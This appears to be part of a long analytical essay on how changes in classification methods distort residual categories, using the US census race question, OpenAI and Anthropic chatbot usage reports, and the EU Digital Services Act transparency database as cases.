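| | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Write-in areas for White and for Black | None | One each, with six example groups |
| Instruction beside Some Other Race | "Print race" | "Print race or origin" |
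| Characters captured from a written answer | 30 | 200 |
| Codes per write-in area | Up to two | Up to six |
| Order of coding when an answer named more groups than the limit | Races before Hispanic groups | Left to right |
| Code lists | Separate lists for race and Hispanic origin | One combined list |

The Bureau gives the example of a person who writes "Cuban", "Thai" and "Filipino" on the same line. In 2010 the two available codes went to Thai and Filipino, so the person counted as Asian. In 2020 all three entries got a code. Cuban is not a race under the 1997 standard, so the same answer counted as Asian and Some Other Race. In another example, the 2010 system cut off "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American" after the first two letters of "Portuguese".

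CTData's *Recent and Proposed Changes in How the Census Bureau Collects and Processes* explains that the Bureau had already classified Hispanic answers to the race question as Some Other Race in 2000 and 2010. The rule affected more people in 2020 because the form now asked everyone who marked White or Black to write in an origin, and the coders could record more of what they wrote. A person who marked only White and wrote "Argentina" on the line beside it, which the 2010 form did not have, was counted as White and Some Other Race.

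### The gap that was already there

Long before 2020, many Hispanic people had no suitable race to mark on the census form. Population Reference Bureau's *Changing Race and Ethnicity Questions on the U.S. Census Form* explains that many don't separate race from ethnicity as the federal definitions do, and that an answer such as "Mexican" or "Salvadoran" means more to them than the races on the form. The Census Bureau had intended Some Other Race to be a small residual category, but it was the third-largest race category in both 2000 and 2010. Presenting the bureau's research, Bentley and Jones (2017) warned that it could become the second largest in 2020, and it did. A bureau official later said that its research had predicted the results, as reported in The Independent's *Census ready to study combining race, ethnicity questions* (2022).

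The 1997 standard assigned people of Middle Eastern or North African descent to the White category. But in focus groups held alongside the 2010 census, participants from this group told the Census Bureau that they did not see themselves in any of the categories, and they often asked for their own.

The out-of-category rate would hardly have revealed this second gap. Bentley and Jones found that when a form has no Middle Eastern or North African category, about 85% of the people who report such an identity do so under White. Schneider, in *What the 2020 census shows us about race and ethnicity*, puts their number in 2020 at 3.5 million. If most of them answered as people did in the Bureau's tests, a group of several million with no category of its own was counted mostly under White.

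The answers of the 4.6 million non-Hispanic people in the residual category don't point to any one missing category. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Over Half a Million People Self-Identified as Brazilian in 2020 Census* (2023), Brazilians were the largest group among them, excluding Hispanic answers and general ones such as "multiracial". Schneider reports that 1.9 million people chose Some Other Race and described themselves as multiracial or multi-ethnic.

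### Was the multiracial increase real?

Starr and Pao argue that the multiracial increase was mostly an illusion created by the new method. They start with the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the same Bureau. In 2019, still using the old method, it put the multiracial share at 3.4%. The 2020 census put it at 10.2%. The population can't have changed that much in a year.

The pattern by age has been used to argue that neither more multiracial births nor changing identities caused the rise in the multiracial count between 2010 and 2020. Either cause should have produced the largest rise among the young, as happened between 2000 and 2010. Instead the count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over and by smaller percentages in younger groups. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because so few older people had counted as multiracial that even a small increase would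 be a large percentage. On the Bureau's figures, the multiracial share rose by 9.5 percentage points among children (from 5.6% to 15.1%) and by 6.7 points among adults (from 2.1% to 8.8%), so the increase in points was larger among the young. But the adult increase is still hard to explain by births, since most adults in 2020 were already adults in 2010.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the 2019 and 2021 American Community Surveys. Between the two, the survey adopted nearly the same changes as the census, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the Race Question* (2021) confirms. Over those two years, the number of Hispanic people recorded as White alone fell by about two-thirds, and the number recorded as White and Some Other Race grew roughly eightfold. Starr and Pao also looked at people with ancestry in Kenya, South Africa or Zimbabwe, which have sizeable white minorities.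 The new rules treated origins in these countries as Black, and many people in this small group moved from White alone to Black and White.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Starr and Pao could not see what people had written under the race question, so they used answers to the survey's separate ancestry question instead. The form and the coding also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the new write-in lines from that of the new codes. It does show that the jump came when the method changed and not gradually over the decade.

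The Bureau does not dispute this. It attributes the differences "largely" to better questions, processing and coding, along with some demographic change. Starr and Pao disagree with the Bureau about which count was wrong. The Bureau holds that the new method records more fully how people identify, and that the 2010 census therefore missed many multiracial people. Starr and Pao reply that an origin is not an identity. They argue that when someone marks only White and mentions a grandparent's country, the Bureau overrides the answer that person has already given.

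An audit sample could not settle the disagreement between the Bureau and Starr and Pao, because the result would depend on the labellers' instructions. Labellers would agree with the Bureau if told to code every origin on the form, and with Starr and Pao if told to record the race a person chose.

### Whether anyone recoded the old answers

Double coding would at least show how much of the rise came from the new coding rules. The Bureau published a table matching its 2010 codes to its 2020 codes. But when Starr and Pao wrote in 2024, it had not published what the 2020 counts would have been under the 2010 procedures, or how many people marked a single race but were recorded under two or more. It also had not released the full written answers that outsiders would need to work this out.

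The Bureau can't fully recode the 2010 answers under the 2020 rules, because its system kept only the first 30 characters of each, and most people who marked White or Black had no line to write on. But it could run the 2020 answers through the old rules by cutting them to 30 characters and applying the old order of priority. A second run that ignored the new White and Black write-ins would give a rough idea of how much they added.

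Even then, the Bureau would not know how people would have answered the old form. Small differences on a form can change what people write. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports that the 2000 census left out the usual examples from its Hispanic-origin question, and that data users worried people had given general answers such as "Spanish", which would lead to undercounts of specific groups. Measuring such an effect requires an experiment in which similar people get different forms.

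### A randomised repair test

The Bureau ran such an experiment in 2015, the National Content Test. It randomly assigned different versions of the questions to about 1.2 million addresses, including some in Puerto Rico. The response rate was 51.9% (Jones and Bentley, 2017, *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*). The Bureau oversampled smaller groups by neighbourhood. One stratum consisted of areas where at least 45% of residents were Hispanic (Jones, Breese and colleagues, 2017, *Designing and Mapping a Diverse Sample of Race and Ethnic Groups*).

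The test compared three formats. One kept separate questions on Hispanic origin and race. The other two used a single combined question that listed "Hispanic" alongside White, Black and the other race categories, with either write-in lines or detailed checkboxes for specific origins. Half of the designs also had a Middle Eastern or North African category. The Bureau also varied the instructions and wording, and it interviewed some respondents again to see whether they gave the same answer.

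Starr and Pao quote the main result from the Bureau's report. With the combined question, the share of respondents counted as Some Other Race, alone or with another race, fell from 10.2% to 1.5%. The Hispanic share rose from 11.3% to 12.5%, the White share fell from 78.6% to 75.2%, and the Black share barely changed.

Part of the fall comes from how answers are coded. A person who writes "Mexican" counts as Some Other Race under a separate race question but as Hispanic under a combined one. Bentley and Jones acknowledge this, though they believe the main reason is that Hispanic people found a category for themselves.

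Other results support this interpretation because a coding rule could not easily have produced them. On paper, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question. (People whom the categories don't cover may leave the question blank, and those blanks don't appear in the residual category.) Online, where the form prompted people once before letting them move on, the figure was about 2%, still higher than the overall nonresponse to the combined question. About 70% of Hispanic respondents to the combined question marked only Hispanic, and a U.S. Census Bureau briefing reports that the second interviews confirmed this preference. Hispanic respondents also answered more consistently across the two interviews with the checkbox version than with separate questions.

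The Middle Eastern or North African category passed a stricter test because the Bureau had defined in advance who belonged in it. The definition included nationalities that appeared in more than half of the 15 published definitions of the region that the Bureau consulted. When the category was on the form, nearly 80% of people who reported such an identity used it. About 80% of people who wrote "Iranian" did so under White when the form lacked the category, and 85% did so under the new category when it was available. The Bureau also oversampled neighbouring groups that its definition left out. Somalis stayed almost entirely under Black (98% without the new category and 94% with it), but the share of Armenians under White fell from about 90% to 70%. The category therefore mostly attracted the people it was meant for, though the result was less clear for Armenians.

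Two other tests gave similar results. In an experiment during the 2010 census, Some Other Race was as high as 7% with separate questions and under 0.5% with a combined one. The U.S. Census Bureau (2018) reports that a 2016 test within the American Community Survey confirmed the findings on both the combined question and the new category.

The 2015 test also helps explain the rise between the two censuses. The Bureau says it tried out its new question design and coding in that test. On the forms with separate questions, there were about 90 people in Some Other Race for every 100 Hispanic respondents, compared with about 40 in the 2010 census and 80 in 2020. If identities had been shifting steadily, the 2015 figure should have fallen between those two. The comparison is rough, because the test's respondents were less often Hispanic than the country as a whole, but the result is consistent with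 a jump caused by the new method.

The test results favor Starr and Pao's side of the dispute over the multiracial count. With the combined question, only 5.5% of Hispanic respondents chose two or more of the traditional races, whereas the 2020 census recorded 32.7% of Hispanic people that way. But the results also cast doubt on the older figures. About half of Hispanic respondents were counted as White alone with separate questions, compared with 19% with the combined one. Many people wanted to answer "Hispanic" to the race question but could not. The 2010 procedures classified many of them as White, and the 2020 procedures classified many similar people as both White and Some Other Race. The race question lacked a Hispanic option in both years, and the 2020 coding made more of the effect visible.

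### The 2024 standard

Nine years after the test, the Office of Management and Budget adopted the fix in *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which replaced the 1997 standard. The new standard requires a combined question, a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and the collection of detailed origins, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024). Federal forms must offer at least seven categories, and the definition of White no longer includes groups such as Egyptians and Iranians. Central Florida Public Media's *Next U.S. census will have new boxes* (2024) gives the original deadlines as September 2025 for agencies' plans and March 2029 for changing their forms.

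The standard is still formally in force, but its use in the census now looks doubtful. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) said the new provisions "continue to be in effect" but postponed both deadlines, the second to September 2029. That December, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported the first public confirmation that officials were considering not using the new categories. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Bureau dropped its plan to adopt the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 standard, according to a federal notice cited in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). A field test for the next census, which ended in August, used the 2020 questions.

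In September 2026 the Bureau went further and proposed dropping all questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that every census since 1790 has covered the topic and Congress has final authority over the count. The Bureau argues that a shorter form could encourage more people to respond. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the proposal had drawn more than 100,000 comments by 1 November, a day before the deadline.

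If the Bureau does adopt the combined question, it will have to decide again who counts as multiracial. Starr and Pao calculate from the 2015 test that about 30% of Hispanic people would be multiracial if the Bureau counted anyone who marks Hispanic and a race, but only 5.5% if it counted just those who mark two of the older races. Under the current proposal, the Bureau could instead take race from government records and other surveys. It has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers in 2030. Replacing them would be another change of classifier, with no new census answers to check it against.

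## Chatbot usage reports: new users, changed habits and new tasks

Companies that run chatbots publish reports on what people use them for. They sort a sample of conversations into a fixed list of topics or tasks, and readers compare the shares from one report to the next. Between reports, the user base grows, the product gains features, and the company often changes the model that sorts the conversations. To protect privacy, the companies also try to keep their researchers from reading users' conversations, so an ordinary audit sample is hard to get.

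### How OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT*, released by OpenAI in September 2025, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The later study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan reused its 24 topics. The sample covered only consumer plans and excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who were not logged in, people who had opted out of model training, and people who gave their age as under 18. A kind of request that comes mostly from teenagers or company accounts could therefore be common on ChatGPT but missing from the sample.

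Software removed personal details from each message, and GPT-5-mini then assigned the message to one of the 24 topics. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because many messages are unclear on their own. For example, "10 more" is impossible to classify without the user's previous request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. Without that context, a classifier would put many such messages in the residual category, and adding topics would not fix the problem.

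The researchers combine the topics into seven groups. Three of them (Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing) make up about 77% of use. A fourth, "Other/Unknown", contains the topics "Other", "Unclear" and "Asking About the Model". Growth in this group would be hard to interpret, since only "Other" is likely to hold requests that the topic list doesn't cover.

The researchers checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share for research. They report that the model's guesses "correlate highly" with those of people given the same instructions. They also released the model's labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so outsiders can compare the labels with the messages.

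This is a fair test of the instructions, but it is weaker evidence about errors on ChatGPT itself. People who know that researchers will see their conversations may ask for different things, and WildChat's users had chosen a different product. No one on the team saw any ChatGPT messages, so the study can't show whether the error rates are the same there.

### The same users, asking for other things

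The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages also grew, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but the others grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. The model had to classify each message as either "likely part of work" or "likely not part of work". The researchers got similar results when they added "uncertain" as a third option, so the forced choice probably didn't produce the rise.

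The researchers attribute most of the rise in the non-work share of ChatGPT messages to changing use within each group of users who signed up at the same time. Later groups also sent a larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones.

The evidence comes from people who had first used ChatGPT by the end of June 2024. These earlier users sent practically all the messages that month, so their non-work share was about 53%, the same as the overall share. As the overall share rose, theirs stayed very close to it. If newcomers had caused most of the rise, the earlier users' share would have stayed near 53%. The gap between the two shares at the end is the newcomers' contribution. For example, if the earlier users' share had reached 71% by the time the overall share was 73%, earlier users would account for 18 of the 20 points of the rise.

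### Dividing a rise between composition and behaviour

When every group has a rate in both periods, a team can divide the change exactly, with a formula that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955:

*change in overall rate = sum over groups of (change in share × average rate) + sum over groups of (average share × change in rate)*

The averages are over the two periods. The first sum is the part due to composition, and the second is the part due to changes within groups.

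In a variation on the earlier example of a chatbot with developers and casual users, casual users go from 20% to 40% of the traffic, and the out-of-category rate also rises a little within each group.

| | Developers | Casual users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 80% → 60% | 20% → 40% | 100% |
| Out-of-category rate | 2.9% → 3.4% | 6.4% → 7.0% | 3.60% → 4.84% |
| Composition part, in points | −0.20 × 3.15 = −0.63 | +0.20 × 6.70 = +1.34 | +0.71 |
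| Within-group part, in points | 0.70 × 0.5 = +0.35 | 0.30 × 0.6 = +0.18 | +0.53 |

The overall rate rises by 1.24 points. The growing share of casual users accounts for 0.71 points, and higher rates within the groups account for the other 0.53. A team that saw only the total might look for a new cause of the whole rise, when more than half of it would have appeared even if no user had changed their habits.

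With averages, the answer doesn't depend on which period is the baseline. With the starting rates and shares instead, composition would account for 0.70 points and within-group change for 0.52. The remaining 0.02 would come from casual users' share and rate rising together, so it couldn't be assigned to either component. That remainder is trivial here, but it can be large when both shares and rates change a lot.

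The formula doesn't show what caused the 0.53 points within the groups, so the team still has to find that out. The team also can't apply the formula directly to a group that didn't exist in the first period. ChatGPT's newcomers had no rate in June 2024, which is why the comparison with older users is useful.

### Users who leave and groups nobody recorded

A group's rate can change even when no member's own rate does. Suppose 1,000 people sign up in the same month and each sends the same number of requests. For 800 of them, 3% of requests fall outside the categories, and for the other 200, 10% do, so the overall rate is 4.4%. If half of the 200 then stop using the product, the rate for the remaining 900 people is 3.8%. Under the formula, this drop would count as an improvement within the group.

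*Survivorship bias* can hide a missing category. People whose requests the assistant handles badly have the most reason to leave, and when they do, their requests that fit no category disappear from the data. Following only the accounts active in both periods avoids mixing leavers with stayers, but the stayers are the people the product suits. It is better to report the stayers' change and to show separately what the leavers used to ask and what the joiners ask now.

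The ChatGPT result could be partly of this kind. Someone whose employer buys a business account may keep the personal one for private questions. Their work messages then leave the sample, and their sign-up group seems to have turned to private matters even though its members are asking for the same things across two accounts. The study also counts messages, not people, so a group's non-work share rises if members who mainly ask private questions write more often. Messages per active user grew in every sign-up group. The finding that established users drove the rise seems sound to me for accounts, but it is weaker evidence that individuals changed their habits.

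A second problem arises when nobody recorded the group that matters. In one of the opening examples, casual users grew from 20% to 60% of the traffic and the overall rate rose from 3.6% to 5.0%, though the rate didn't change among casual users or developers. If the company had recorded only each user's country, and every country had the same mix of developers and casual users, each country's rate would have risen from 3.6% to 5.0%. The formula would then count all 1.4 points as changes within countries.

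The mix of ChatGPT users changed by gender and country as well as by sign-up date. Among active users with a name typical of one gender, the share with a masculine name fell from about 80% soon after the launch to 48% in June 2025. Use also grew faster in low- and middle-income countries. An apparent change in behaviour within a sign-up group may therefore come from a change in the group's mix of countries or genders. A team can check this by repeating the calculation with every grouping it has, though an unrecorded grouping could still change the result.

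### Anthropic's list of occupational tasks

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses a much longer list. Its Economic Index uses Claude to sort conversations by O*NET, a US database that describes occupations by the tasks workers do, such as modifying software to correct errors. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million Claude.ai conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025 and found more than 3,000 different tasks. Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis for 5 to 12 February 2026.

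Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks grew from 21% of use in January 2025 to 24% that November, then fell to 19% the following February. By then, personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Yet almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. Counting all samples so far, the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks in the data barely moved from 49%.

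It is not certain that people were bringing a wider range of requests or that the list covered all of them, though both appear true at first.

Very different changes in usage could produce the same percentages, because each sample contains about a million conversations regardless of the site's total traffic. The table sets November's traffic at 100 and shows three changes that would lead to February's shares. It assumes that work, coursework and personal use add up to 100%, which puts work at 46% in both months.

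| | Work | Coursework | Personal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | 46 | 19 | 35 | 100 |
| February, if total traffic is unchanged | 46 | 12 | 42 | 100 |
| February, if personal use is unchanged | 38 | 10 | 35 | 83 |
| February, if total traffic doubles | 92 | 24 | 84 | 200 |

In the last row, students use Claude more than before, even though coursework has a smaller share. Anthropic reports that sign-ups were increasing, so a case like this is more likely than the one in the row above. The same caution applies to an out-of-category rate, which can rise because requests that the categories cover have gone elsewhere.

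### New users, holidays or another product

Anthropic explains the new mix by casual users signing up, students being on holiday and coding moving to another of its products.

Comparing accounts by age helps show how much of the rise in personal use new users could explain. In February, personal use made up 44% of conversations for the newest accounts and 38% for accounts a year old, a difference too small to explain the whole rise. If a fifth of all conversations had moved from year-old accounts to brand-new ones, personal use would have risen by about 1.2 points, but it rose by 7. Accounts more than a year old may have had lower shares of personal use, in which case new users could explain more of the rise. However, the share for year-old accounts in February was above November's average for all accounts, which suggests that established users' conversations had also become more personal.

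The link between sign-ups and greater variety isn't straightforward either, because people who had joined within the past six months had slightly more concentrated use. Their ten most common tasks made up 22.2% of their use, against 20.7% for people who had joined earlier. Newcomers could still have made overall use more varied if their most common tasks differed from those of earlier users, because no ten tasks would then cover both groups well. A fall in the top-ten share therefore doesn't mean that any person or group has started using the chatbot for more kinds of tasks.

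The account-age figures are also subject to survivorship bias. Anthropic notes that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. If many of them were casual users, the remaining year-old accounts would suggest more professional use than was typical of everyone who signed up then.

School holidays explain some of the fall in coursework. Anthropic notes that students in some countries were on their winter break during the February sample. But holidays can't account for the increase in personal use compared with work, because personal conversations still rise from 43% to 48% of the rest when coursework is left out of both samples.

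Comparing February with the previous February would measure the holiday effect, but Appel and colleagues only introduced the split into work, coursework and personal use with the November sample. The next best option would be to compare countries. The November data include use by country, so with the same breakdown for February, a researcher could look only at countries where students were in class during both weeks. If coursework fell there as well, the calendar was not the main cause. An older series gives some reason to doubt the holiday explanation. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), educational tasks rose from 9.3% to 12.4% of use between the first sample and August 2025, when most schools in the northern hemisphere were closed. However, those tasks also include teachers' own work, and growth in the number of students using Claude could have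 hidden a seasonal dip.

The third explanation is that programmers had moved from the chat site to Claude Code, a coding tool whose traffic appears in Anthropic's data on its application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to the model. OpenAI's researchers suggest something similar for ChatGPT, where technical help fell from 12% of use in July 2024 to about 5% a year later.

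When requests that fit an existing category move to another product, the out-of-category rate rises among the requests that remain. Suppose 35 of every 100 requests are about coding, and 1% of those fit no category, compared with 5% of all other requests. The overall rate is 3.6%. If half the coding requests move to another product, the rate among the remaining requests is about 4.2%, although the number of uncategorised requests has fallen slightly. Nobody has changed what they ask for, and the same people may still be using both products.

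The published figures give mixed support for migration between November and February. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 35% in February, so their share did not fall. But Anthropic also writes that this share had fallen by 18% since August 2025, which would take it from about 36% to roughly 30%. The two statements can't both be right if they use the same measure, and the size of the move depends on which is right.

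Migration can also change what counts as one item. Claude Code breaks a piece of work into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. When a programmer moves from chat to Claude Code, work that was one conversation under "correct errors" may become twenty records under several headings. Appel and colleagues explain that they had to analyse API records as single exchanges because nothing links each record to earlier ones. A fragment from the middle of a session is harder to classify than the whole session, just as "10 more" is hard to classify without the message before it. A company that wants to rule out migration should follow the same accounts across all its products and count pieces of work the same way in each.

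All three explanations are plausible, and they overlap. The holiday effect can't explain the shift from work to personal use, and account age seems to explain only a small part of it. That leaves coding tasks moving off the chatbot and established users changing their habits, and the February figures don't separate the two.

### What the sampling week can do

In a report from June 2026, Anthropic replaced its week-long samples with continuous ones and could see how use changes from day to day. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. (These figures combine ordinary chat with Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks, so they don't continue the earlier series.)

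A difference of nearly 15 points between Friday and Saturday is twice the change between the November and February samples. If 3% of work and coursework requests and 7% of personal requests fell outside a list's categories, the out-of-category rate would rise from 4.4% on weekdays to 5.0% at weekends. A team that compared a Wednesday with a Sunday would find an increase caused only by the day of the week.

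The comparison between November and February avoids this problem because both samples ran from a Thursday to a Thursday, so each contains one weekend. But sampling whole weeks doesn't remove the effects of holidays, deadlines or events. Anthropic's February sample had more questions about sports, and that week included the Super Bowl and the opening of the Winter Olympics. Interest in those events may explain some of the apparent shift towards casual use.

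On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped abruptly on the 16th. Suppose a list had no category for tax, and tax requests were normally 0.3% of the total. On 14 April they would be 2.4%, and if the classifier marked most of them as fitting no category, the share of uncategorized requests would jump by nearly two points. By the time the team had written a tax category, few tax requests would still be coming in.

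Adding a category would still be right, as with the casual users' old gap, because tax questions lacked one all year. If a team dismissed the jump as seasonal, the jump would return the next April. Testing the repair on seasonal requests therefore requires items from the peak, and a comparison over time requires the same dates in different years. Continuous sampling helps with both because it shows whether a rise began on the day of a deadline, at a product launch or gradually.

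New features can also look like a missing category. Image requests and other multimedia work grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT use, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator. OpenAI's list already had a topic for creating images. On Claude.ai, searching electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% of use between the spring and August of 2025, and the September report links this to the release of web search. A sudden rise after a launch is good evidence that the launch caused it, but the team still has to check whether the list has a category for the new requests.

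### Why few new tasks is weak evidence of coverage

Anthropic found almost no new tasks in February, meaning that nearly all the O*NET tasks in the sample had occurred before. People may still have asked for new things. O*NET is a fixed list, so the classifier can report a task as new only if it is an existing entry that no earlier request had matched. If O*NET has no entry for a request, the classifier can't report it as a new task, but can put it in the residual category or assign it to the nearest entry.

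Anthropic's wage estimates suggest that its classifier often matches questions unrelated to work to occupational tasks. The company gives each task the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. Between November and February, the average for Claude.ai conversations fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Anthropic attributes this mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, about things like sports results and the weather, and to a decrease in coding. Such questions can lower the average wage only if the classifier has matched them to an occupational task.

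Forced assignment may be a tolerable approximation for a study of the labour market, but it can't be used to check whether the list covers what people do, because it removes the evidence. Suppose a new kind of request grows to 3% of traffic and the classifier puts only a tenth of it in the residual category. The out-of-category rate rises by about 0.3 points. The other 2.7 points are spread over existing tasks, and if there are 30, each gains less than a tenth of a point. No new task appears, and the share of the ten most common tasks falls a little, so a missing category can look like diversification.

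Overlapping entries also make the task counts harder to interpret. O*NET has two versions of "modify existing software to correct errors". Between the spring and August 2025 samples, Appel and colleagues found that one rose from 2.5% to 3.8% of use while the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. Users had no obvious reason to switch from one to the other, so it is more likely that the classifier began assigning similar conversations differently. If a classifier divides conversations more evenly between near-duplicates, the top-ten share also falls, even when people ask for the same things.

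After several samples of about a million conversations, most of the tasks that people ever bring to Claude will already have appeared, so the number of new ones falls from report to report whether or not the list is complete.

A better test starts with the conversations. Alongside O*NET, Anthropic groups requests into clusters that it builds from the data rather than from a predefined list. The clusters with the newest users include writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. If the conversations in one of these clusters were scattered over dozens of O*NET tasks, that would suggest O*NET lacks a category for them. If nearly all were assigned to one task whose description fitted them, O*NET would pass the test. This is close to the repair test, with the cluster as the candidate category, and it requires a table showing how each cluster's conversations are distributed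 across O*NET tasks.

Anthropic's *Data Documentation* does not describe that table for the November data. The files cross both O*NET tasks and clusters with the same several variables, but not with each other. They do show how much of each task's use is personal, which gives outsiders a rougher test. If most conversations assigned to an occupational task are personal, the task may be absorbing requests that fit nothing on the list. But it may also be a task that people do in their own lives, such as planning a trip, so a high personal share is a reason to look further but doesn't establish that a category is missing.

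### "None" and "not_classified"

The same documentation has two labels for conversations without a category. "None" means that the attribute is absent, for example because there is no collaboration or the classifier selected no task. "Not_classified" means that Anthropic filtered the data for privacy or that the conversation could not be classified. Baselight, a site that hosts datasets, has a copy of the September 2025 documentation that defines "not_classified" in the same words, so the definition seems to have been stable.

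For O*NET tasks, "none" is the closer of the two to a residual category. For other variables, it can be a valid answer. In the June report, Anthropic's classifier labeled 93% of conversations as producing an output, such as an explanation or a document. The other 7% are not evidence that the list of outputs is too short, because some conversations may produce nothing.

A rise in "not_classified" could come from a stricter privacy filter, more unusual requests or a classifier that fails more often, and a monitoring team can't tell which from the label alone. Privacy filters remove details that only a few people share, so a new kind of request may be labelled "not_classified" while it is still rare. Once it is common enough to pass the filter, the classifier may assign it to an existing task.

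Anthropic calculates each occupation group's share from classified tasks only, so the number of conversations with no classified task also affects these shares. Suppose coding makes up 34 of every 100 conversations and 5 have no classified task. Coding's published share is then 34 out of 95, or 36%. If the number without a classified task rises to 15 and coding stays at 34, coding's published share rises to 34 out of 85, or 40%, even though coding is no more common among all conversations.

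Appel and colleagues' January report may show a difference of this kind. It gives computer and mathematical tasks as 34% of Claude.ai use in one place and 36% in another, and as 46% and 52% of API use. If only the higher figures leave out conversations with no classified task, then about 3% to 8% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% to 13% of API records had no classified task. I infer this from rounded numbers, and the figures may differ for some other reason. A higher unclassified share would make sense for the API, since its records are isolated fragments.

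The evidence is firmer for a smaller classification in the same index, in which Anthropic sorts conversations by how people work with Claude, as automation (handing over a task) or augmentation (working on it together). The share that fitted neither fell from 3.9% in August 2025 to 3.0% in November. The labelling model changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 in between, so the fall may be due to the new classifier rather than to the categories fitting the conversations better.

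Appel and colleagues call the effect of changing the labelling model modest. When they relabelled the August conversations with the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. It had been 41% in January 2025, so half the rise since then disappears with the older model's labels. The share then fell from 49% to 45% between August and November, when Sonnet 4.5 took over the labelling. The January 2026 report treats this fall as a shift in how people used Claude. It may be one, but in the previous report a change of labelling model had moved the share by the same amount.

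It is less clear which model labelled the February conversations. Anthropic's list of data releases mentions Opus 4.5 and 4.6 beside that sample, but these may be the models people were using, not the one that sorted their conversations. If the labelling model changed again, some of the fall in the top-ten share could come from another reshuffling of conversations among near-identical tasks. Anthropic could settle this by running both models on the November conversations, and could also publish the shares of "none" and "not_classified" from each.

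## "Other violation" in the EU's content moderation database

In the European Union (EU), hundreds of online platforms sort their moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account, into one shared list of categories. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, requires them to explain each decision to the affected user in a *statement of reasons*. They must also file the statement, without personal data, in a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have filed since September 2023, and other online platforms since February 2024.

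In the six months to September 2026, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* website. The most used category was a residual one, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", though the website doesn't give its share. The database leaves out the posts and products, so outsiders can't audit a sample of the labels.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) standardises platforms' periodic transparency reports and lists seventeen high-level categories. Fourteen name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as scams, self-harm or violence. The other three are residual: one is "Other violation", one covers complaints that don't specify what is illegal, and one covers public authorities' orders that don't specify it. The database uses the same list without the category for orders, so it has sixteen.

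### The ground for a decision and its category

Every statement has separate required fields for the *ground* of the decision and its category. The ground is either that the content is illegal or that it breaks the platform's own terms. A decision based on the platform's terms can still have a specific category. For example, a platform that removes a post under its rule against bullying would give its terms as the ground and "Cyber violence" as the category.

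*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms gave their own terms as the ground in 99.8% of them and illegality in 0.2%. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) misreads the 99.8%, which describes the ground, as the share of statements in the residual category. The database had no category called "Other violation" until July 2025, and many of the statements gave specific reasons. TikTok cited harassment and bullying in 33% of its terms violations, and Pinterest cited adult content in 87%.

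The 99.8% isn't a good measure of how much removed content is legal, either. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) points out that LinkedIn and Pinterest report content that breaks both the law and their rules as a terms violation. Only Snapchat, of the eight platforms studied, systematically used an optional field to mark such cases, and it marked 28.9% of its terms-based decisions as also involving illegal content.

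### Classifying the rules

Ranucci and colleagues could not read the moderated content, so they studied the rules that platforms claim to enforce. They collected 447 English-language documents from 31 large platforms and search engines and split them into passages of up to 8,000 characters. They used GPT-4.1 to classify each passage, giving it the category names, their official sub-categories and 20 examples. It could assign a passage several categories or none, and had to quote evidence for each one.

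GPT-4.1 made 6,225 category assignments, of which 1,330 (21.4%) were to "Other violation". The next most common category, intellectual property, had 753. The 21.4% is a share of assignments, not an estimate of the share of passages or of moderation decisions. A platform must choose a single main category for each decision, whereas GPT-4.1 could, and often did, add "Other violation" to a passage that already had a substantive category. It assigned "Other violation" alongside scams 352 times.

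GPT-4.1 could also choose "Not captured by any high-level category", which isn't on the Commission's list, but did so only 31 times. This is only weak evidence that few rules lack a category, because the model could have put such rules under "Other violation" or left them without a label.

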